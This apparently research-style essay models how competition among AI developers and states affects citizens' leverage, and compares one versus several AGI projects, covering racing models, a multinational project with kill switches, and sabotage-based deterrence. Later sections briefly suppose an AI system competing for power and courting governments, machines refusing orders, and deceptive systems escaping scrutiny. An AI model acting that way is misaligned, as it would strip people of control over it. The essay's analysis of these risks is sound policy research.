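Almost all of this happened while companies and governments needed ordinary people to buy AI subscriptions, pay taxes, build data centers and vote. Both claims about rivalry are consistent with power holders courting people in those conditions. The claims differ on what happens when AI can do most of the work, and no event from 2025 or 2026 can test that directly.

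The companies' planning suggests that they still take the public seriously. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They were also trying to influence the rules that would follow by educating members of Congress. Executives would have little reason to do either if they could safely ignore voters. OpenAI said it prepares for a range of scenarios and treats none as inevitable.

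The evidence also comes mostly from the United States. China is in the same AI race, but only Americans could vote on data centers or replace a governor who supported them. Their leverage in November came from elections and local permits, which existed long before the race.

Local permits may also give towns less leverage over time. Curi reports that analysts think about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States for 2028 is at risk of delay, so companies have good reason to bargain now. They will have less reason once they have built what they need or found other places to build it. A town could still tax a finished data center, since the owner can't easily move it, but it could no longer stop the owner from getting the computing power.

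## When does rivalry make citizens worth courting?

American towns could bargain with AI companies in 2026 because several companies were looking for sites at once and needed the towns' permission. A simple model can separate these two causes. The number of rivals affects how much they spend on beating one another, and citizens' usefulness to them affects how much of that money goes to citizens.

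### A contest for power

Suppose *n* equally capable rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, such as control of a government. Each spends *c* on citizens' support, through wages, payments or services, and *m* on machines. A rival's strength is

strength = *cᵃ* × *m*¹⁻ᵃ,

where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much citizens matter. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total strength. This contest is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

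A rival gets the most strength for its money by spending the fraction *a* on citizens and the rest on machines. All the rivals do this, so strength is proportional to spending, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one rival spends *x* and each of the others spends *y*, the first can expect to gain

*Vx*/(*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*) − *x*.

It keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when

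*V*(*n* − 1)*y*/(*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)² = 1.

Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so *x* = *y*. Each then spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the same total for rivals who have only one way to spend money. Citizens receive the fraction *a* of that total. The table shows how much they receive when the prize is worth 100.

| Rivals | Total spending | Citizens' income if *a* = 0.6 | Citizens' income if *a* = 0.05 |
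|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 75 | 45 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 99 | 59.4 | 4.95 |

Going from two rivals to four raises citizens' income by half, whether the rivals need citizens a lot or a little, because rivalry multiplies citizens' value to the rivals. It can't replace that value, though. A hundred rivals who barely need citizens pay them only about a sixth as much as two rivals who do need them.

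The rivals also have to be close in strength. If one of two rivals must pay three times as much as the other for the same strength, Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants give total spending of 37.5 instead of 50. If it must pay nine times as much, the total falls to 18, and citizens get less than 11 even when *a* is 0.6. The weaker rival expects to lose and spends little, so the leader doesn't have to spend much either. A third rival whose costs are at least double those of two equal leaders spends nothing. So even if dozens of companies built AI, it could be that only two or three had a reason to court citizens.

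### Machines that can do the same job

In this contest, a rival has no strength without citizens' support, so citizens keep their share of the spending however cheap machines become. That assumption fits elections reasonably well, since a party can't win without votes, but it fits policing badly, because a robot might do the officer's job.

If citizens' support and machines are perfect substitutes, a rival's strength is the sum of what it buys from each. Suppose a unit of strength costs 10 from citizens and 11 from machines. Two rivals competing for a prize of 100 spend a total of 50, all of it on citizens. If the price of machines falls to 9, they spend all 50 on machines and citizens get nothing. *Additive multi-effort contests* (Hausken, 2020) shows more generally that when different kinds of effort add up and returns don't diminish, a contestant uses only the most cost-effective kind.

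When each source of strength has diminishing returns, rivals usually use several. If a rival's strength is the square root of the units of citizens' support it buys plus the square root of the units of machines, for example, citizens get half of its spending when the two cost the same per unit. They get a tenth when machines cost a ninth as much, and a hundredth when machines cost 1/99 as much. Citizens' leverage could fade over many years or disappear after one more cut in the price of machines, depending on how closely machines can imitate what people still do.

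### A ruler who fears only revolt

A lone ruler spends nothing on competing with rivals but may still pay citizens not to revolt. If the ruler faces a 20 percent chance of losing 100 to a revolt, removing that risk is worth 20, but if the chance is 1 percent, removing it is worth only 1.

AI could cause such a fall by giving a ruler robot soldiers and police that obey every order, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns. Human forces limit how much harm a government can do to the part of the population they come from, as *Gradual Disempowerment* points out, but robots have no family ties to the public.

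The theory that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution relies on the same calculation. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) states it as a rule that the elite gives people exactly enough to make them prefer not to revolt. The threat of revolution therefore determines how much people get, even though no revolution occurs. The paper's example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

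But 20 is only the most this ruler would pay. If police could remove the risk for 8, citizens couldn't expect more than 8. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models this choice. In the model, workers are more likely to revolt successfully when owners' share of income is large relative to theirs. A state that represents the owners can limit automation, fund public services that workers would risk losing if they revolted, or repress the workers.

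In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output, while buying people off costs more as machines replace more workers. A state may therefore begin by providing public services and switch to repression as its stock of machines grows. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak, the state usually ends up using repression. A stronger threat also makes repression more attractive, because only weak threats are cheap to buy off. This reverses the simple calculation that more dangerous people get more money.

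Competition among owners leads to more automation than they would want as a group, because all owners share the small risk of revolt that each company adds by automating. A state acting for the owners would limit automation while it feared the workers. If it no longer feared them, it would automate even more than competing companies do, because that would lower the share of income that goes to wages.

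There are historical examples of all three responses. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed protests when miners feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer who offered a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use it so that the poor could keep earning their food.

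### Carvalho on the end of mutual dependence

Both calculations depend on citizens being able to offer or threaten something. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which they can do neither. Feudal lords exploited peasants but needed them to grow food and run their estates. Industrialists needed healthy, educated workers. Once AI and robots supply labor and expertise, he argues, elites will have no material reason to pay for schools, clinics or a basic income.

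He expects this to happen whether a few companies control AI or anyone can afford to run it. In the contest, *a* would approach zero and the number of rivals would hardly matter.

Rich families might even stop selling things to the public. In Carvalho's example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and do its housework. The family needs no customers, and the state has no wages or sales to tax. Citizens would lose their leverage as both buyers and workers.

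Even so, Carvalho suggests that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on a sympathetic faction, to protect competition and freedom. The contest shows how little protection rivalry could offer if no faction needed citizens. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, which would give ordinary people seats whether or not any faction found them useful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes creating a new kind of dependence by having a government give each person a unique key to a portion of computing power. Only that person could activate the portion or lease it to others, so people could withhold computing power as workers now withhold labor.

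In the contest with two rivals and *a* = 0.05, the rivals spend 47.5 on machines. If half of that pays for computing power and citizens' keys control a quarter of the supply, citizens earn about 5.9 from their keys, more than twice the 2.5 they get for their support. More rivals would raise this income, since together they would spend more on computing. But someone still has to guard the data centers, and a government that could override the keys could quickly take this leverage away.

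### Would one generous power holder be enough?

Some power holders might support citizens simply because they want to. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of being generous, independently of the others. With one power holder, citizens have a 30 percent chance of finding a generous one. With three, the chance that at least one is generous is

1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 percent.

If each power independently has a 30 percent chance of being generous, replacing one dominant power with three equal rivals leaves the expected share of resources in generous hands at 30 percent, because each rival controls only a third. Having three rivals makes it less likely that none of them is generous, but it also reduces the chance that all of them are from 30 percent to 2.7 percent.

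If supporting the whole population takes a small part of the world's resources, one generous power holder could pay for it, so three power holders look much safer than one. But if each supports only the people in its own territory, an average citizen's chance of living under a generous one is still 30 percent. The three leaders may also come from the same small circle and share its attitudes, in which case the chance that at least one is generous falls back toward 30 percent.

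Generosity could also make a power holder lose. Suppose two rivals have equal budgets and one spends part of its budget on citizens who can't help it win. The table shows the generous rival's chance of winning. In the last column, the chance depends on the tenth power of strength, so a small lead matters much more.

| Share given to citizens | Chance of winning in the original contest | Chance if small leads count for more |
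|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 44.4% | 9.7% |

Even under fierce competition, states can be a little generous to their citizens, and that might be enough if AI makes the world very rich. To be more generous, a state needs protection from its rivals. With a reliable nuclear deterrent, it could survive while somewhat weaker than they are. In *Anarchy as Architect*, weaker forms of society can likewise survive when rivals can't easily conquer them.

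Carvalho doubts that the goodwill would last. A feudal lord dealt with a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and owed them traditional duties, but families served by robots could live apart from everyone else and lose their sense of belonging to the same nation. If this reduced each power holder's chance of being generous to 10 percent, citizens facing three power holders would have a 27.1 percent chance of finding a generous one, slightly lower than the chance they began with under a single ruler.

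### Elections that still bind

Machines can't vote, so an election that decides who governs keeps *a* high even when nobody has a job. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters in such an economy would be furious about being shut out of a boom and might stop it from arriving. Voters could also slow the loss of their other leverage by limiting automation. Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, find that when wealth is more concentrated than labor, majority voting leads to less automation than a competitive market would.

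But the money parties spend to win support doesn't have to go to voters. Corchón's first example of a contest is two parties buying advertisements. If AI makes persuasion cheap, parties may find it cheaper to persuade people than to improve their lives.

In *Polarization by Design*, an elite that faces no later elections changes public opinion whenever the policy it wants is worth more than the cost of persuasion. Suppose the policy is worth 1, and persuading a share *x* of the public costs 100*x*². The elite would pay to persuade up to 10 percent of people, enough to overcome opposition of 60 to 40. If AI cuts the cost to 4*x*², it would pay to persuade up to half the public, enough to win a vote on a policy that everyone had opposed. A rival elite could pay to persuade people back, which is one reason for citizens to want more than one elite.

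Elections may also stop deciding who governs. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a cycle in which inequality weakens democracy by giving elites more influence, and the weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality. They think a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed up this cycle. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their own model to begin with a democracy, and find that owners become more willing to support a coup as their capital grows.

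Rivalry might help preserve elections. Carvalho notes that elections can help elite factions share power by settling which faction governs next. An elite that AI had united around a common interest might no longer need elections. Citizens would then lose their votes because the factions had stopped competing, even if citizens behaved as before.

### When people can leave

The contest also leaves out emigration. Suppose a newcomer's work is worth 10 a year to a country and their public services cost 6. Two rival countries could each offer up to 4 more to attract the newcomer, and a government that treated its people badly would lose them to the other country. If AI reduces the value of the work to 1, each newcomer costs a country a net 5 a year, and each government would prefer that newcomers go to the other country.

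Production, innovation and military strength have always depended on the size, health and skill of a country's population, and Carvalho thinks AI could end that connection. If it does, states could remain fierce rivals without competing for people.

People who take something valuable with them when they leave would keep this leverage. Carvalho gives the example of France, where a steep rise in top tax rates in 2013 drove away high earners and raised little money. The government abandoned the policy in 2014. Owners of AI companies might be able to threaten to leave long after their former employees no longer could.

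A generous country could still admit people who had nothing to offer it. If supporting everyone took 1 percent of the world's resources, a country with a third of those resources could do it with 3 percent of its own. The 65.7 percent chance would then matter to people everywhere, as long as their own governments let them leave.

### Deals between rivals

Rivals have a strong reason to stop competing. In the contest between two, each wins half the time and spends 25, so each has an expected gain of 25. If they agreed to divide the prize equally and spend nothing, each would gain 50, and citizens would lose the 30 they had been getting. With four rivals, such a deal would raise each one's expected gain from 6.25 to 25.

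An agreement among rivals to stop spending is hard to keep because, if all the others stop, one rival can win the whole prize for almost nothing. Repeated play can still sustain the agreement, as in the delegation game between East and West, if one act of cheating ends it for good. With two rivals, it holds if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, and with four, the chance must be at least four-fifths. More rivals therefore help citizens because they spend more and find it harder to collude.

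Carvalho thinks collusion among AI companies could be easy if the government limits the number of leading companies and exempts them from some antitrust rules. Rivals can also be less independent than they look. In one of his examples, an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls 111 companies, worth $300 billion, with an investment of $90 billion. He therefore wants regulators to examine who controls companies as well as each company's market share.

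Citizens need rivals to cooperate on some things, such as keeping human vetoes over AI weapons. But the trust and inspections that make a weapons treaty possible could also help the same leaders agree to stop competing for public support. A weapons treaty between two governments carries less of this risk than a broad pact between them, and much less than a pact between parties within one country, because competition between those parties gives voters their influence.

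### Machines with aims of their own

Although AI has so far done what its owners wanted, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it won't always, and that it will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. The threat of punishment that laws use to guide people may not work on autonomous AI systems, and these systems could undermine a government from outside its borders. Automation would also leave more people with no work and little reason to support the regime.

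Citizens could become worth paying again if machines sometimes disobey. In the example where machines and people are perfect substitutes, rivals stopped buying citizens' support when a unit of strength cost 9 from machines and 10 from people. If one machine in five refuses orders, a unit of reliable strength from machines costs 9/0.8 = 11.25, and rivals go back to buying support. They stop again if the machine price falls below 8 per unit. The calculation assumes that disobedient machines only fail to help. Machines that attacked their owners would make people more valuable, but by then it might be too late to hire them.

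An AI system might also compete for power itself and court people while it still needed them, as Agent-4 courted governments. If it joined two human rivals as an equal contestant, total spending would rise from 50 to about 67. With *a* at 0.05, citizens' income would rise from 2.5 to 3.3, but they would also face a one-in-three chance that the whole prize went to a system with no reason to care about them.

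## Would one AGI project or several leave citizens safer?

The number of AI rivals is partly a political choice. A government could merge its country's AI companies, as the American government does in Hadshar's story about Project Fortress, or it could make the leading company share its technology with the others. The debate over these options is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. By that definition, citizens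 will have lost most of the leverage they get from work by the time AGI arrives, so something else would have to protect them.

### What a merger would change

Hadshar and Davidson compared one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. But companies also compete to look responsible, by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research. A government could also regulate the race without merging the companies.

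The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Merging the American companies would pool their computing power, which might lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead would let the United States pause at the most dangerous stage. But if the merger saves the United States six months, and China responds by merging its own companies and also saves six months, the lead stays the same and everyone has six months less to prepare. A government that merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

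A single project would be easier to guard against theft. If five projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their models to thieves, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. Merging the projects would cut that chance to 10 percent if thieves tried no harder than before, but they probably would try harder because the merged project would have the best models in the West.

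Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. If AGI projects merged into one, no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, which would make AI-enabled coups easier. The single project also wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so the public might have to make do with much weaker AI. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good. They are very unsure, but they think it is a mistake to be confident that a merger would be good.

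Their conclusion depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, which they put below 10 percent. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of dictatorship from 5 to 10 percent, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misaligned AI is 10 percent, the merger cuts it by only 2 percentage points, which is less than the 5 points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk is 75 percent, the merger cuts it by 15 points and is the safer choice. People who disagree about merging the companies may therefore disagree only about how hard AI is to align.

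Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the cost of training will force AGI development into a single project. If AGI earned $300 billion and cost each project $100 billion to train, two projects could split the revenue and still make $50 billion each. Some people favor planning for a single project because they expect training costs to make one inevitable.

### Racing to the Precipice

The case for fewer projects rests largely on the claim that competition makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this claim. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at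 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. The cut costs it *ε*/*n*, because it would have won one time in *n* anyway and is now less safe when it does. The gain equals the cost when

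*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5. The table gives the risk of disaster for *µ* = 1, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
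| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking risks will help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at 1, which means complete safety. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

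More teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters much more than cutting corners (*µ* = 10). If enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that only coming first counts, but an article in Lawfare argues that an AI race has no finish line, because knowledge leaks and a leader's progress often helps competitors catch up. If second place were worth nearly as much as first, teams would take fewer risks. The model also assumes that enough care removes all danger. A lone team is certain to win in the model, so it has no reason to take risks, but a real monopoly could still build a dangerous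 system through error or ambition. Finally, the model counts an AI that works as a success even if its owner uses it to rule everyone else.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

Teams in that model choose their precautions once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both companies risk a disaster whenever the leader's AI is ahead of it. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible.

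Knowing a rival's position helps here, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*. If companies can hide their newest systems for a while, one can build a larger lead before the other reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. The two results are compatible because this knowledge encourages recklessness when competitors can't adjust during the race, but supports restraint when each can respond to the other's moves.

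Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks at companies that could each win a commercial prize but all share the danger. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. A common rule limiting how much computing power each company uses to make AI more capable would reduce the risk to 6 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between cases is more informative than the figures themselves.

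Companies could also get that reduction without merging. In Gan's model, they would slow down just as much if each published all its findings immediately, since none could get ahead. A voluntary promise about safety would do much less. On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

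Competition may also keep companies racing to build AGI even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens once there are enough companies. A catastrophe would hit a company that had dropped out as hard as one still racing, so each may as well try to win.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Their choices depended on what their opponents did, their fear of falling behind, and their attitudes to risk. But the participants didn't answer to voters or regulators, who might change a real company's choices.

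### One project under several governments

Forethought's 2026 proposal would keep the advantages of a single project without leaving one country in charge. Its model is Intelsat, which governments set up to run communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its systems and use its lead to slow down when necessary.

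The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, so the United States could not make them alone. Each founder's leaders could shut down the project's data centers with a kill switch. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six founders.

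Suppose one democratic leader in ten would like to rule without opposition. A national project then has a 10 percent chance of being led by such a person. If the leaders of the nine founders are independent of one another, the chance that at least six of them want this is about 1 in 16,000. That difference is the best reason to prefer this plan to an American project. But leaders influence one another, and half the computing power would be on American soil, where a determined president might find a way around the switches. Forethought itself lists bureaucracy and concentrated power among its main doubts.

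Merging the West's projects would also leave projects elsewhere separate. Rendall and colleagues cite a count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries in 2020, and warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. Forethought proposes giving cheap access to AI and a share of the profits to countries that stop training frontier models, and excluding other countries from trade in AI. Under its proposal, China could join, but not as a founder.

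Governments would hold all the votes and switches. German voters could elect a chancellor who promised to use Germany's switch, but they couldn't use it themselves, and people outside the member countries would have even less say. The treaty is interim, and governments would settle the permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. That timing is also a problem, because they might well be negotiating just after their citizens' work had lost most of its value.

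### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want several AI powers to remain, each able to sabotage another's attempt at dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to stop it, because the rival might lose control of its AI, or might keep control and dominate everyone else.

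Rivals could sabotage an AI project by secretly tampering with a training run, hacking a data center's cooling system or, at worst, firing missiles at the data center. Building a data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies could still get inside. If each rival has a 50 percent chance of disabling a project, the project has a 50 percent chance of surviving one rival but only a 12.5 percent chance of surviving three that act independently. More AI powers would therefore strengthen this kind of deterrence, but they would also make a mistaken attack more likely.

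The plan requires rivals to know when to strike, so Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities counts against it. An intelligence explosion could begin in a data center that also serves ordinary customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Without inspections, a state might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

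Deterrence would give citizens very little to enforce. It could stop their government from dominating other countries, but not from automating its own police with AI that no foreign state considers a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise building data centers far from cities, so that an attack wouldn't kill many people. That is sensible, but it would also mean fewer towns could refuse a permit.

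### Putting AI in many hands

Other writers want to spread AI as widely as possible. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a government in charge of both AI and the economy would have no reason to give up its power, even if it had promised to. Its example is the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship gave Stalin control of a state that had no incentive to wither away.

Its alternative begins by removing the dangers that lead people to demand central control. Governments would pay for defenses such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Developers would then build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, much as personal computers gave individuals abilities that only large organizations once had. A small business could train a model on its own knowledge and stay competitive.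 According to the essay, AI will still outcompete most people eventually, but the hope is that by then many of them will own part of the AI economy.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about work that the Foresight Institute funds, adds that a single organization would attract ruthless people who wanted to run it. Fewer outsiders would also test its AI, so a deceptive system would be more likely to fool the organization.

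Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommends spreading protective technologies openly. ForkLog reports that he thinks serious projects need a plan to keep power from concentrating within them, as well as a plan to make money. Ethereum is an awkward example, because one of its developers complained that Buterin's opinion effectively sets the rules for the whole network. Even when formal control of a system is widely distributed, everyone may still follow one person.

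The main objection concerns weapons that are easier to use than to stop. Suppose each person or group with access to such a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody uses it that year is about 0.1 percent with ten holders and 63 percent with 10,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that engineered diseases are such a weapon, because a disease spreads by itself while a cure takes time. Attacks on power and water systems may be too, since operators often leave old software unrepaired for years.

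If better defenses stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, the yearly chance of a successful one with 10,000 holders would fall to about 1 percent. But the defenses would have to be that good against every such weapon, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It seems more sensible to spread AI for medicine, accounting or checking a government's claims than to give everyone a system that can design a virus.

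Wide distribution of AI models would give citizens the most direct kind of control. A person with a model on their own computer can keep using it to earn money, organize or investigate officials, whatever its developer later decides. But the most capable systems may need far more computing power than individuals, or even most countries, can afford. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that middle-sized powers may never catch up if AI starts improving itself. Safety measures could also weaken citizens' control. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their permission. This would help stop terrorists from using AI, but a government could also use it against its opponents.

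### Mixed designs

The organization that trains AI doesn't have to be the one that sells it. Hadshar and Davidson describe a single project that would only train and test models. It would share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. They also describe several independent projects that would need a central body's approval before training much more capable models. Here is how these designs compare with two others.

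| Design | What power holders could enforce | What citizens could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer, several sellers | The trainer could stop supplying a seller; sellers could go to court if their contracts allowed it | A change of seller, but not of the underlying model |
| Several projects, one approval body | The body could forbid a training run, and rivals could report cheating | A change of company, and votes for the government that appoints the body |
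| A public project beside private ones | The government could direct its own project, but not the others without new laws | Votes on the public project's leaders and budget |
| One project under several governments' votes | Founders could block major decisions or shut down data centers | Votes in their own country only |

With one trainer, sellers would compete on price and service, which would help customers. But a bias or secret loyalty in the trainer's model could reach every seller's product. If sellers had copies of the model itself, they could search it more thoroughly for such problems and keep serving the public for a time if the trainer cut them off. Hadshar and Davidson still consider this weaker protection than having rival trainers. A company with rivals shares its technology with customers to keep them, while a monopoly shares only as long as policy requires it to.

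They also suggest requiring a leader that has pulled ahead by itself to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold every year, competitors would be about a year behind. During an intelligence explosion they might be only weeks behind, but even a few weeks could then be a large advantage.

An approval body could impose something like the common rule in Gan's model while leaving citizens several companies to choose from. Critics of such regulation warn that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Voters could replace a government that let this happen, if they found out and elections still worked. That would be unlikely unless the body published its decisions and the reasons for them.

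A cautious public project is easier to try because nobody has to close a private one. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that it could encourage private competitors to be more careful, and Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. But in Gan's model, when one developer is careful, its rivals slow down only partly, and they may even speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what they already have. Citizens could still benefit from a public supplier that their parliament controlled, even if it didn't slow anyone else down.

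A project under several governments could also give citizens' representatives a more direct role. Forethought's plan gives the kill switches to national leaders. Parliaments or supreme courts could have switches too, so that a president would need their agreement as well as that of other leaders. That would help only if a switch worked without the cooperation of the government guarding the data center.
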